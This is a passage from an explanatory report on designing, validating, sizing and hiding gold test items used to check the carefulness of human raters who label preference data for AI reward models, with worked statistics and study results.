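| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes, with ties removed |

For most datasets, the model matched the existing answer more than 90% of the time on the most certain tenth of comparisons. Two other reward models gave similar results. The researchers suggest using the method to produce candidates and having human experts make the final selection.

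The experts' review is essential because, at 90% accuracy, four keys in a set of 40 would be wrong. A rater who made no mistakes would then score 36, which is also the expected score of someone who answers a fifth of the items without reading them. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the datasets rather than in the model's predictions, but nobody can tell which without checking them.

The 90% also overstates how well the method tests human preference. UltraFeedback's answers came from GPT-4. The PKU-SafeRLHF answers came from safety labels, after the researchers removed every pair in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. Removing ties from Chatbot Arena took out many of the comparisons that a rater would find hardest to judge.

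Liu, Zeng and colleagues report the same reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of the better and worse responses. The model was right on 88.9% of the easy pairs but only 42.1% of the hard ones, where style favours the worse response. The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing. A large gap between the scores the model gives two responses can therefore reflect polish or length.

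Zhang and colleagues tested it on comparisons that four people had judged. On average, it gave its preferred response a probability of 0.84 when the raters clearly agreed on a winner and 0.76 when most of them called a tie. That gap is uncomfortably small, though it may be wider among the tenth of comparisons with the highest probabilities.

A gold item can be debatable even when a reward model is nearly certain of the answer. In one item that Liu, Cai and colleagues chose for an experiment with paid raters, the user asks how to harvest endangered species cheaply while avoiding legal attention. One response suggests hiring people licensed to obtain the species legally, and the other says that no efficient legal way exists and recommends protecting habitats. A reward model had assigned its preferred response a probability above 0.9999. Raters told to pick the safer response were probably meant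 to choose the second, but the first gives a poacher very little help, and a careful person could hesitate.

Requiring high certainty also favours pairs that are easy to judge. A rater who skims half the items might still get nine in ten of those right, because the better response is obvious at a glance. If the rater gets all the others right, the overall score is 95%, and the formula puts η at 0.9 when it should be 0.5. Liu, Cai and colleagues say that gold items should resemble the ordinary work, and theirs come from the same pool, but the clearest tenth of a pool is not typical of it. An organisation could reduce the problem by first grouping comparisons by length and topic, then taking candidates from every group.

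### Accepted answers, ties and strength scales

After deciding which response is better, the organisation must still decide which ratings count as correct. On the six-point HelpSteer3 scale, it makes sense to accept all three ratings that favour the better response, because "slightly better" and "much better" mean different things to different people. The OpenAI summarisation team worked out a separate confidence threshold for each labeler, above which it expected 80% of that person's choices to match the researchers'.

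The set of answers accepted as correct changes how often a guess succeeds. If a random click is right with probability g, expected gold accuracy is η + (1 − η)g. On the six-point scale, g is 1/2, as in the earlier formula. On a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, g is 2/5 if only the two points on the right side count and 3/5 if the middle counts too. A rater with η = 0.8 would score 88% on average under the first rule and 92% under the second, so organisations should not apply the same pass mark to both.

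Accepting the middle option on every item also lets a rater who always chooses it pass them all. It is better to reject ties on items with a clear winner and to include a few items where a tie is the only accepted answer, such as a pair of responses that differ only in one interchangeable word. Excluding ties from the calculation, as OpenAI did when measuring agreement, lets raters raise their percentage by avoiding hard decisions, so the share of ties should appear next to the score.

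Sometimes neither response is acceptable. The annotators for PairPref marked every reply they considered acceptable. Both annotators accepted none in 20 of 400 situations, and at least one accepted none in 46. If the screen has a "neither valid" button, the accepted answers for an item with two poor responses should include that option, or the organisation should drop the item.

Absolute scores need a wider tolerance because some raters are stricter than others. In *DARC*, raters gave each response a satisfaction score from 0 to 10, and the suggested rule excluded anyone with more than 20% of gold items outside a set tolerance. If the key gives two responses 8 and 3 and the tolerance is two points, a strict rater who gives them 5 and 0 fails on both, even though the gap between the scores is exactly right. Graham and colleagues objected in 2013 that checks against expert scores would discard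 consistently lenient raters for the same reason. Checking the difference between a rater's two scores, instead of each score separately, avoids this problem.

### One pair from draft to approved gold item

Checking keys thoroughly is worthwhile because the gold set determines which raters' judgments are kept. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025), people compared video clips at several levels of compression. After the researchers cleaned the data with their original gold items, lightly compressed video appeared to be almost two points worse than the reference. With a new gold set, the difference was 0.09 points, close to what theory predicted. Every session also included a second set of gold items that was not used for cleaning, and the workers who remained after cleaning passed 97.5% of those.

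Suppose a preference item has the prompt "In no more than 40 words, explain to my eight-year-old why the Moon seems to change shape." Both responses are correct. Response 1 has 36 words, and Response 2 is more charming but has 46. Under the guidelines, breaking an explicit length limit is a serious fault, so the item's author proposes Response 1 as the key.

Three experts judge the draft separately. Two choose Response 1. The third chooses Response 2 and writes that six extra words will not trouble a child. The rule does not say how serious a small excess is, so this reading is reasonable and the draft fails. The author extends Response 2 to 120 words, three times the limit, without adding any factual errors. Because the text has changed, all three experts judge it again, and this time they all choose Response 1.

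The author then records the rule that decides the item, the accepted answers (all three degrees in favour of Response 1) and a one-sentence reason. If nobody can write that reason without using "feels" or "reads better", the item tests taste.

The organisation next tests the item on 20 trusted raters, who see it during their ordinary work, and will approve it if at least 18 give an accepted answer. An item that 97% of careful people get right will pass this test 98% of the time, and one that only 70% get right will pass 3.5% of the time. Suppose that 19 raters choose Response 1. The organisation asks the twentieth why they disagreed, learns that they overlooked the limit, and approves the item. If that rater had given a good reason, the organisation could have sent the item back.

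The trusted raters should not be chosen solely for their results on earlier gold items by the same author, because they would then tend to share that author's blind spots. The process takes 26 judgments, which would cost about $18 at the top of Skywork's range. If 500 raters eventually see the item, that is less than 4 cents per showing.

Approval of a gold item is provisional. After showing the item 40 times to raters who score at least 90% on the other gold items, the organisation retires it if seven or more have missed it. This rule wrongly retires an item about 0.3% of the time if the true miss rate among such raters is 5%, and correctly retires it about 98% of the time if the true rate is 30%. The organisation should also retire an item at once if a relevant fact or guideline changes, or if strong raters miss it more often than weak ones. It must then recalculate every score that used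 the incorrect key.

### Whose taste the key imposes

One objection to all these methods is that gold items may teach raters to imitate the requester and penalise those who judge differently. OpenAI's summarisation team openly used its own judgment as the standard. It defined the goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments" and kept the labelers who met a minimum level of agreement with the researchers.

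Gold items that depend on taste can make raters in the minority look far less careful than they are. Suppose 10 of 40 gold items have answers that are correct only if you prefer short responses, as 70% of raters do. A careful rater who prefers detail will get all 10 wrong and score 75%. The formula then gives η = 0.5, so the organisation would wrongly conclude that this rater ignores half the work.

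Removing raters who hold the minority preference will also look like a success. If raters split 70 to 30 on a set of pairs, two chosen at random agree 58% of the time. Dropping the 30% raises agreement to 100%, although nobody has become more careful. Graham and colleagues made this point in 2013 about checks based on agreement with experts, which automatically raise measured consistency.

The standard reply is that gold items should test only what the guidelines settle, and for most commercial projects this is a good answer. The Moon item follows this rule, since a rater who prefers long explanations can still see that 120 words is more than 40. A requester is entitled to ask for a particular kind of judgment, and raters who accept the job can apply a rule they would not have chosen.

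Limiting gold items to cases the guidelines settle works less well when the guidelines settle very little. OpenAI's instructions for comparing summaries listed six qualities in rough order of importance and added that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Labelers were to learn the balance through practice and feedback. Gold items based only on firm rules would not test this balancing, even though it was most of the job. Items that did test it would measure how closely labelers matched the researchers' taste.

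The reply also assumes that people agree on when a rule applies. Liu, Cai and colleagues told their raters to choose the response less likely to "harm or offend society", but what people find offensive varies between societies. A rater from another country can follow that instruction faithfully and still choose a different answer from the key. An organisation can look for such disagreements by comparing how groups of raters answer each item, counting only raters who do well on the other items, but a small group may never see an item often enough for a difference to show.

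Finally, the guidelines may contain the preference in dispute. For example, the HelpSteer3 rule that favours the shorter of two tied responses is a matter of taste. Enforcing it is fair if the company wants a model with that style, but defeats the purpose if the project aims to learn what different people want. Community Alignment, which told raters to rely on their own opinions, limited its tests to responses that had nothing to do with the prompt. This avoided penalising raters for unusual views, but the tests could detect little more than whether someone had read the text.

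## How many gold items to use and how to read the score

Even with a correct answer key, a rater's score on a few gold items is a rough estimate of the rater's accuracy. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) compares a worker who gets 1 task in 3 wrong with another who gets 10 in 30 wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is a third for both, but the worker with 3 tasks may have been unlucky on one. An organisation that dismisses people based on so few tasks will lose good workers and may get a bad reputation among the rest.

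### Reading a score of 18 out of 20

Suppose a rater gets each gold item right with the same probability a, the rater's true accuracy, and that the items are independent. The number of correct answers out of n then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. The standard error of the observed score is

√(a(1 − a)/n).

For 18 correct out of 20, substituting the observed 0.9 for a gives a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/20) = 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points. The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 76.9% to an impossible 103.1%. The formula fails for a perfect score because the standard error is then zero.

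Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the textbook interval is unreliable even in samples that look large. With 100 trials, it contains the true value 95.2% of the time if the true proportion is 0.106, but only 91.1% of the time if it is 0.107. For samples of 40 or fewer they recommend either the Wilson interval or a similar one named after Harold Jeffreys. The Wilson interval has a simple formula. With observed score â and z = 1.96,

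centre = (â + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z/(1 + z²/n) × √(â(1 − â)/n + z²/4n²).

For a score of 18 out of 20, the centre is 0.836 and the half-width is 0.137, so the interval runs from 69.9% to 97.2%. Under the coin-flip model, this corresponds to a commitment rate between 0.40 and 0.94, so the rater may be careful almost all the time or may be ignoring more than half the work. Even a score of 20 out of 20 gives an interval with a lower bound of 84%.

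The interval is too narrow if the items are not independent. If four of the 20 depend on the same length limit, a rater who has forgotten that rule will probably miss all four, so the set provides fewer than 20 separate pieces of evidence. Spreading gold items across many rules reduces this problem.

Published quality figures often rest on samples that are too small. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) collected the error rates that dataset creators had reported, which averaged 8.27%, and calculated a 95% interval for each. Almost all the intervals were very wide.

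### Pass marks and repeated testing

Suppose an organisation gives each rater 20 gold items a week and sets the pass mark at 15 correct. A rater whose true accuracy is 90% will fail about 1.1% of the time, which seems acceptable. But a rater whose true accuracy is 70% will pass about 42% of the time, and one at 80% will pass about 80% of the time.

A higher pass mark catches more weak raters but fails more good ones. If the organisation requires 17 correct answers out of 20, the 70% rater passes 11% of the time and the 90% rater fails 13% of the time. No pass mark on 20 items keeps both errors below 5%.

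Small weekly risks also add up. The 90% rater passes any one test with probability 0.98875, so the chance of at least one failure in 50 weeks is

1 − 0.98875⁵⁰ ≈ 43%.

With a pass mark of 17, a good rater is almost certain to fail at least once in a year. An organisation that removes people after one failed week will therefore lose many of its good raters within a year, although their work has not changed.

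A simple correction is to act only on two failures in a row. With the pass mark at 15, this cuts the good rater's risk over 50 weeks from 43% to about 0.6%. The 70% rater, who fails 58% of the weekly tests, still takes less than five weeks on average to fail twice in a row. The rule is much less effective against the 80% rater, who fails only one week in five.

### The number needed to tell two raters apart

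The number of gold items needed depends on which accuracies an organisation wants to distinguish and how often it will tolerate a mistake. For example, it might want to pass raters who are 90% accurate and fail those who are 80% accurate, accepting a 5% chance of error in each case.

With n items, the scores of 80% raters have a standard error of 0.4/√n, and those of 90% raters 0.3/√n. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard errors above the mean, and another 5% lie as far below it. The pass mark must therefore be at least 1.645 × 0.4/√n above 0.8 and at least 1.645 × 0.3/√n below 0.9. Both conditions can hold only if the two distances fit into the gap of 0.1:

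1.645 × (0.4 + 0.3)/√n ≤ 0.1, so n ≥ (1.1515/0.1)² ≈ 133.

The pass mark is then about 86%. If gold items make up 5% of the queue and a rater judges 300 comparisons a week, the rater sees 15 gold items a week and takes about nine weeks to reach 133. By then the rater has judged about 2,700 comparisons, which the organisation may already have used for training.

The same calculation for other pairs of accuracies shows how quickly the number grows as the gap narrows.

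| Accuracies to tell apart | Gold items needed | Weeks at 15 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | about 40 | 3 |
| 80% and 90% | about 130 | 9 |
| 85% and 90% | about 470 | 31 |
| 90% and 97.5% | about 100 | 7 |

The last row corresponds to commitment rates of 0.8 and 0.95. About 100 items suffice only if every careful person agrees with the key. If the rater and an expert each favour the same response with a probability of only 0.8, the gap in expected scores shrinks to 2.7 points, and telling the two rates apart would take about 3,300 items. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that, on three real preference datasets, a company would have to inspect 100 to 500 of a rater's ordinary comparisons even under ideal conditions, because most of the comparisons were close calls. Far fewer were enough on a fourth dataset, where preferences were mostly clear.

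### What a 30-question screen can do

OpenAI screened its mathematics labelers with 30 questions and required a score of at least 75%. If each question counts as right or wrong, a labeler needs 23 correct answers to pass, since 22 is only 73%. This simplifies the actual test, in which labelers marked several steps per question, but it shows what a screen of that length can achieve.

| True accuracy | Chance of passing | Chance of failing |
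|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 85% | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| 80% | 76.1% | 23.9% |
| 75% | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| 70% | 28.1% | 71.9% |
| 60% | 4.4% | 95.6% |
| 50% (guessing) | 0.3% | 99.7% |

The screen is very good at keeping out people who guess and almost never rejects a strong applicant. It is poor at sorting those in between. If half the applicants were 90% accurate and half 70% accurate, about 22% of the people admitted would come from the weaker half.

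Raising the passing score to 26 would let through only 3% of applicants who are 70% accurate, but would turn away 17.5% of those who are 90% accurate. An organisation that keeps testing people while they work can use a lower passing score, because it will have more chances to find the weak raters.

### Pooling results over time

The easiest improvement is to pool each rater's scores over several weeks. Five weekly batches of 20 make 100 items, and with a pass mark of 80 on the total, the 90% rater fails about 0.1% of the time and the 70% rater passes less than 2% of the time. With a single batch and a pass mark of 15, the 90% rater fails 1.1% of the time and the 70% rater passes 42% of the time. Pooling requires no extra gold items, but the organisation has to wait longer before deciding.

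Pooling makes it harder to notice a decline. Suppose a rater gets 90 of the first 100 items right, then loses interest and gets only 12 of the next 20. The overall score is still 85%, but the score on the latest 40 items would be about 75%. A sensible compromise is to keep both scores, using the overall one to judge a rater's general level and the recent one to decide when to look more closely.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

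A fixed test of 133 items wastes effort on raters who are obviously good or bad. A sequential test checks after every item whether the evidence is strong enough to stop. The standard version, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares how well two hypotheses explain the answers so far.

Take 90% and 80% accuracy as the two hypotheses. A correct answer is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely from the better rater, while a miss is only half as likely. Multiplying these ratios together after each item gives the strength of the evidence, and for 5% errors each way the test stops when the product reaches 19 or 1/19. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and, after rescaling, produces a rule that anyone can keep on a spreadsheet:

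1. Start the rater at 0.
2. Add 1 for each correct gold item and subtract 5.9 for each miss.
3. Clear the rater at +25 and flag the rater at −25.
4. If neither has happened after 133 items, stop and apply the ordinary pass mark of 114.

A rater who misses no gold items passes after 25, and one who misses the first five is flagged immediately. A rater who answers 80% or 90% of them correctly typically needs roughly 65 to 75 items, about half the number a fixed-length test requires. At 15 items a week, that takes about five weeks instead of nine.

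The cap in the last step matters because a rater whose accuracy is near 85% can stay between the two limits for a long time. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, studied a related problem, in which an inspector checks labels from a batch and decides whether to accept the batch. They cap a sequential test by stopping at the fixed design's sample size and applying that design's pass mark. In simulations on film reviews with about 2% wrong labels, one fixed design needed 305 inspections. An uncapped sequential test with the same error targets needed 620 on average, and a capped one needed 155.

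Klie and colleagues found that, over a range of error rates, methods of this kind required up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. A test that stops early shows whether a rater is above or below the threshold, but it gives a poor estimate of how far. Klie and colleagues describe their capped boundaries as an approximation.

Restarting the test whenever a rater is cleared brings back the problem of repeated testing. If a good rater finishes a run every five weeks and each run has a 5% risk of flagging them, they have about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once in 50 weeks. Moving the lower limit from −25 to −45 reduces the risk to about 0.5% a run, or 5% over the 50 weeks, but the organisation then needs nearly twice as many items to flag an 80% rater.

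### Shrinking scores towards the group mean

When an organisation ranks hundreds of raters, the lowest scores reflect both poor rating and bad luck. Raters who have answered the fewest gold items are especially likely to have extreme scores. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each score towards the group mean, with the strongest pull on scores based on few gold items.

The organisation first estimates how much raters really differ. Suppose each rater has answered 20 gold items, and the scores have a mean of 88% and a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7.2 points. Since variances add, the standard deviation of the real differences is √(8.7² − 7.2²), or about 5 points.

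The organisation then converts that spread into a number of imaginary items, m. For a group mean μ and a true standard deviation s,

m = μ(1 − μ)/s² − 1 = 0.88 × 0.12/0.05² − 1 ≈ 41.

Finally, it scores each rater as if they had also answered 41 items at the group's average level:

adjusted score = (correct answers + 41 × 0.88) / (n + 41).

A rater who gets 14 of 20 gold items right has a raw score of 70% and an adjusted score of 82%. A rater who gets 140 of 200 right has the same raw score but an adjusted score of only 73%, because that record is much less likely to be bad luck.

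Shrinkage scores raters partly on other people's work, and a careful newcomer might object to that. An organisation that recruits through several vendors also has to decide whether to shrink scores toward one overall mean or a separate mean for each vendor. Separate means predict better when the vendors differ, but they give different scores to people from different vendors whose answers are identical. Shrinkage is therefore easier to defend for deciding whom to test further than for deciding whom to pay.

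Another option is to prefer raters whose accuracy is well established. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers with 10 control questions each and tested a selection method that penalised uncertain estimates. The method always chose fewer than ten workers, yet produced better combined answers than picking as many of the highest scorers as the budget allowed. All the methods improved with more control questions. The simulation did not measure the drawback of selecting so few people for preference work, where a buyer may want a wide range of raters.

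### Adjusting for hard items

Two raters can have the same score because one had easier gold items. Suppose careful raters get easy items right 98% of the time and hard ones 80% of the time. Rater A has seen 15 easy items and 5 hard ones, and Rater B has seen 5 easy and 15 hard. Both got 17 of the 20 right.

A careful person would be expected to score 15 × 0.98 + 5 × 0.8 = 18.7 on A's items and 5 × 0.98 + 15 × 0.8 = 16.9 on B's. Rater A is 1.7 below the expected score and Rater B is slightly above it. When adjusting a rater's score, the organisation should estimate each item's pass rate from different raters who do well on other items. If it has too few answers for that, it can give every rater the same mix of easy and hard items.

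Harder items can also distinguish good raters from poor ones better. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that good workers did significantly better than poor ones on harder tasks, while there was very little difference on easy tasks. A gold set that everyone passes therefore provides little information, however large it is. But careful people are also most likely to dispute the answer keys for hard preference items, so the organisation must check these items more thoroughly.

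### Allowing for wrong keys

If 5% of the keys are wrong, a rater who never makes a mistake will score about 95%. On items with two possible answers, a rater with true accuracy a and a share w of wrong keys can expect a score of

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)w.

The second term accounts for a careless rater sometimes matching a wrong key by accident. If 5% of the keys are wrong (w = 0.05), a rater who is 90% accurate scores 86%, and one who is 80% accurate scores 77%. If the organisation knows w from an audit, it can recover the true accuracy as (score − w)/(1 − 2w), which turns 86% back into 90%.

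The correction removes the bias but not the extra noise. The two raters' expected scores are now closer together and further from 100%, so telling them apart takes about 197 items instead of 133. Rechecking the keys may well take less work than planting about 50% more items.

The formula also assumes that the wrong keys affect raters at random. In practice, most careful raters miss the same few items when they see them, so those items can be found. *SemStyle* (2018), which used the CrowdFlower platform to evaluate image captions, required workers to answer at least 70% of its known-answer questions correctly. The researchers revised or removed the few questions that workers consistently missed.

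In the same project, the size of the gold set limited how much work each worker could do, because the platform never repeated a known-answer question to the same worker and workers had to stop when they ran out. Under that rule, a preference rater who sees 15 gold items a week would use up 750 in 50 weeks.

### Research on how many control questions are enough

*Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, gives the best-known theoretical answer, which is that the number of gold items should grow with the square root of the workload. The paper studies people estimating numbers such as prices. Each worker answers ℓ questions, including k control questions with known answers. Control questions show whether a worker tends to guess too high or too low, but each one replaces a question whose answer the requester wants.

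In their simplest model, a worker's answer is the true value plus a personal bias plus random noise. The requester estimates the bias from the control questions, subtracts it and averages the corrected answers. The error in the result is proportional to

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k).

The 1/k comes from the uncertainty about the bias, and ℓ − k is the number of useful answers left. Setting the derivative to zero gives k = √(ℓ + 1) − 1, which is close to √ℓ for large workloads. The best whole number of gold items is 16 for 300 questions, or about 5% of them, and 51 for 2,700 questions, or about 2%. If workers also differ in how noisy they are, the best number rises to roughly √(3ℓ), which is 27 for 300 questions after a small correction.

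A requester can use fewer control questions by also scoring workers on how well their answers fit with everyone else's. The best number is then about ℓ, the number of answers each worker gives, divided by the square root of the number of questions with unknown answers. With 50 answers per worker and 400 such questions, that is two or three. But this method depends heavily on having the right model. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated biased workers and used a model that ignored bias, the method needed nearly half the questions to be control questions and still did worse than scoring workers on control questions alone.

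They also tested the rules on two real datasets. In one, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, and in the other, 386 people forecast the point difference in 245 American football games. The predicted numbers of control questions were close to the best numbers for football and somewhat too low for prices, though using too few there did little harm.

The square-root rule has since spread as general advice, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) repeats it as a rule of thumb for requesters who score workers on gold questions alone. The rule suits preference rating poorly because it minimises the error in an average of several people's numerical answers. A preference project often has only one label per comparison, so there is nothing to average, and the people running it need to know whether a particular rater is careful.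 Sixteen gold items are enough to correct a bias in price estimates but far too few to tell a rater who is 80% accurate from one who is 90% accurate.

For preference data, Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold items. They also show that extra items help less when raters adjust their effort to the test. If a rater's effort stays fixed, the uncertainty about whether they will earn a bonus shrinks exponentially as the number of items grows. But a rater who is almost sure to pass can relax a little and still expect the bonus. With this adjustment, the variance of the outcome falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of items, so going from 25 items to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. This mathematical result assumes that raters know the rules and can fine-tune their effort, which would be difficult if they never saw their scores.

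### Testing each rater as much as necessary

Most requesters choose a fixed share of gold items and apply it to everyone. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, put the usual range at 10% to 30% and called the choice arbitrary. Three research teams that all extracted relationships from text had used 13%, 20% and 30%, with pass marks of 67%, 80% and 85%.

Bragg and colleagues built a program that decides before each question whether to give the worker a test question, give them ordinary work or dismiss them. It treats each worker as either skilled or unskilled, and allows that they may leave or start guessing at any time. After each test answer, it updates the probability of each of these states, then takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. The reward depends on the accuracy the requester wants. For a target of 75%, the penalty for a wrong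 answer is three times the reward for a right one. The program starts with a fixed policy and switches to choosing actions this way once it has data on enough workers to estimate how common each type is.

In simulations, the program tested new workers heavily, then made about one question in six a test. It gave more tests after a wrong answer. When the simulated workers never stopped trying, the best policy was to do all the testing at the start.

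The researchers also replayed answers from real workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing marketplace, who had matched phrases to Wikipedia entries. The target was 85% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of the answers each policy collected, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Dataset | No testing | Seven tests at the start | Adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | 79.8% (3,857) | 87.5% (2,895) | 90.8% (2,656) |
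| Rajpal | 84.9% (8,885) | 86.8% (7,629) | 87.7% (6,867) |
| LinTag | 76.3% (3,999) | 78.4% (2,842) | 79.6% (1,253) |

On LinWiki, adaptive testing earned 111% more reward than the seven initial tests, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. Accuracy was only 3.3 points higher, but the reward rose so much because it penalises errors heavily. The benefit was largest on LinWiki because some inaccurate workers answered many questions. In the other two datasets, weak workers tended to leave early on their own. Few LinTag workers were above the target, and no policy could reach it.

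The experiment could not test how well the program detects people who stop trying, because the researchers had to shuffle each worker's answers. They also say that gold questions suit only work with objective answers. Preference projects can still use the idea, without the program, for items with a sound answer key. At 300 comparisons a week, a new rater who sees 20% gold items for two weeks and 5% afterwards will reach 133 gold items near the end of the third week, instead of in the ninth week at a constant 5%. Over nine weeks this uses 225 gold items instead of 135, and the organisation finds out about a weak rater some 1,800 comparisons sooner.

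## Placing gold items and keeping them hidden

A gold item measures a rater's usual work only if the rater treats it like any other comparison. If raters can tell which items are tests, a high score shows that they can judge carefully, but not that they usually do. An organisation therefore has to decide how often to plant gold items, where to put them in the queue, how closely to match them to the other comparisons, and whether to tell raters their results.

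### Share of the queue

The recommended share of gold items varies widely. The crowdsourcing platform Toloka has advised at least 1% control tasks, or 5–10% when the pool of tasks is small. *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode*, a guide from the data-labelling company Appen, describes one test question on every page of up to 19 rows, or at least 5%. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes a team that transcribed and translated calls to a health hotline in Mozambique, with three hidden gold calls in each batch of 30.

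The share of gold items determines how quickly evidence about a rater builds up. Someone who judges 300 comparisons a week sees three gold items a week at 1%, and would take 44 weeks to reach the 133 needed to tell 80% accuracy from 90%. At 10% it would take less than five weeks. But each gold item takes the place of a comparison that needed a label, so a 10% share means 30 fewer new labels per rater per week. It also uses up the gold items twice as fast as a 5% share.

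The number of different gold items is a separate choice. CVAT's *Quality Control for Annotation*, a lecture on labelling images, gives an example with 100 images, enough for five jobs of 20. The pool contains three test images (3% of the total), and the software adds two of them (10%) to each job. An annotator who did all five jobs would be shown test images ten times and would see each one about three times.

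### Random or scheduled timing

Potato can insert an attention check every 10 items or at each position with a 10% chance. A fixed interval is easy to set up, but a rater who identifies two checks can predict the rest. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* used a regular rate of about one gold question in five and added an offset so that workers could not anticipate the next one.

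If a separate random draw decides whether each position holds a gold item, raters have no pattern to find, but some are tested more than others. At a 5% rate, a rater who does 300 comparisons a week will see 15 gold items on average, but the weekly number will usually fall between 8 and 22.

A good compromise is to put one gold item at a random position in each block of 20 comparisons. Every rater then gets exactly 15 gold items a week, and the gap between them varies from 1 to 39 positions. But a rater who recognises the gold item early in a block can relax until the next block starts. This problem is worse in Appen's system of one test question per page, because the rater can see where the page ends. Varying the block length between 10 and 30 comparisons makes the boundaries harder to guess and keeps the average length the same.

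### Matching gold items to ordinary work

Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* says that test questions must be indistinguishable from the other data, so that people behave the same way on both. The simplest way to do this is to make gold items from real ones. Appen's *Guide to Test Questions in Quality Flow* says that customers using its newer software can create test questions only from items already in the project. CVAT's *Automated QA, Review & Honeypots* likewise says that the software picks test images at random from those awaiting annotation.

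Astronomers faced the same problem when they asked volunteers to search survey images for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of more distant ones. Real lenses are rare, so *Space Warps* (Marshall et al., 2015) added simulated lenses to real survey images. Fully simulated images might have looked different from the rest, and volunteers could have spotted the tests without learning what a lens looks like.

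In preference work, gold items should match the rest of the queue on features such as topic, prompt and response length, number of conversation turns and the models that wrote the responses. If 30% of the queue is coding questions, about 18 of 60 gold items should be too. Factual questions are easier to turn into gold items, but using only those would leave coding judgments unchecked, and raters might notice. The match also needs regular checking. Scale's test items for OpenAI in 2019 looked like the other items at first but became recognisable as training changed the model's writing.

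The accepted answers also need balancing. Appen advises equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, which here means making Response 1 correct about half the time. Balancing length is just as important. If the longer response wins in 80% of the gold items, a rater who always picks the longer one will score 80%, and the coin-flip formula will give that rater a commitment rate of 0.6.

A hidden test can fail in this way even if nobody works out which items are tests. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* describes a retest of 26 workers whose earlier ratings looked suspicious. Fifteen passed three versions of the gold set but failed a fourth, in which the researchers had changed a surface property that didn't affect how the videos looked. Those workers had apparently been relying on that property instead of watching closely. In a later study, the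 researchers used gold items without the giveaway and rejected 38.8% of submissions based on them.

### Heavier testing for new raters

New raters need more testing because the organisation knows nothing about them. Marshall and colleagues made 40% of a volunteer's first 20 images tests, then 30% of the next 20, 20% of the 20 after that, and 10% from then on. A volunteer saw about 18 tests in the first 60 images. A later search, *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI). VI* (2020), used fewer tests at the start, with one image in three for the first 15, one in five for the next 25 and one in ten after that. Both projects kept testing experienced volunteers, partly because the tests kept them alert.

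The object-detection study on visible gold tried a schedule based on the Fibonacci sequence, with gold at questions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on up to 50, then at one question in 20. Over 100 tasks, 11% of questions are gold, compared with 20% under the regular pattern. Average quality was almost the same with the Fibonacci schedule, the regular pattern or all the gold at the start. But when all the gold came at the start, quality declined as workers went on, whereas it held steady when testing continued.

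Appen's entry quiz consists entirely of test questions. People who know they are being tested may work more carefully than usual, so a quiz is a better measure of how well raters can work than of how well they usually do. An organisation should therefore keep quiz results out of a rater's running gold score. It should also use different items in the quiz and in later work. Appen lets customers reserve questions for one or the other.

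### Silent scoring or immediate feedback

Potato scores gold items silently by default, while Appen shows contributors the answer and the reason for it, because test questions are also meant to teach them. Appen's "Hide Answer" setting hides both the answer and the fact that the question was a test. Appen suggests it for customers who worry that contributors share test questions, but warns that contributors will then learn nothing from the questions.

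The main experimental evidence for feedback comes from *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing*, which studied object detection, not preferences. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk drew boxes around the faces in photographs that contained between 1 and 14 people. After submitting a gold image, a worker saw the correct boxes alongside their own and the number of faces they had missed. The researchers scored how closely the workers' boxes overlapped the correct ones, with 100 as a perfect match. Workers who saw no gold images averaged 73.7, and those who received feedback on about one image in five averaged 75.5. Paying by the number of faces, promising bonuses afterwards and splitting the images into smaller tasks did not raise the average above 73.7.

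An improved version reached 79.3. It showed workers their running accuracy, paid bonuses for good work, gave another gold image after each failure, and blocked workers who failed three in a row and had a low overall average. The larger gain therefore came from combining feedback with consequences, and some of it may have come from losing the weakest workers.

The study had no group that saw gold images without feedback, so silent gold might have worked nearly as well. Workers may have improved because they learned from their mistakes, or because they knew that someone was checking. It is also easier to teach where a face is than which response is better. Feedback on a preference item can remind raters of a forgotten rule, but it can also train them to guess what the requester likes, which is harmful if the project wants their own opinions.

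Unlike silent scoring, feedback lets raters object to a wrong key. Appen's contributors can contest a test question, and the software pauses a job if too many people miss and contest its test questions. With silent gold, a wrong key may go unnoticed until someone examines the pass rates.

An organisation can get most of both benefits by teaching with some items and measuring with others. During training, raters see the answers and the reasons for them. During ordinary work, they get no feedback on individual gold items, but a weekly note describes their errors without identifying the items. For example, it might tell a rater that they twice preferred a response that broke an explicit length limit. The 2020 lens search used a partial version of this. Volunteers who found a difficult simulated lens got a congratulatory message, but those who missed one got no message. This was meant to avoid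 discouraging them, since some of these lenses were impossible to see, but it also meant that they never learned the image was a test.

### An experiment on realistic gold items

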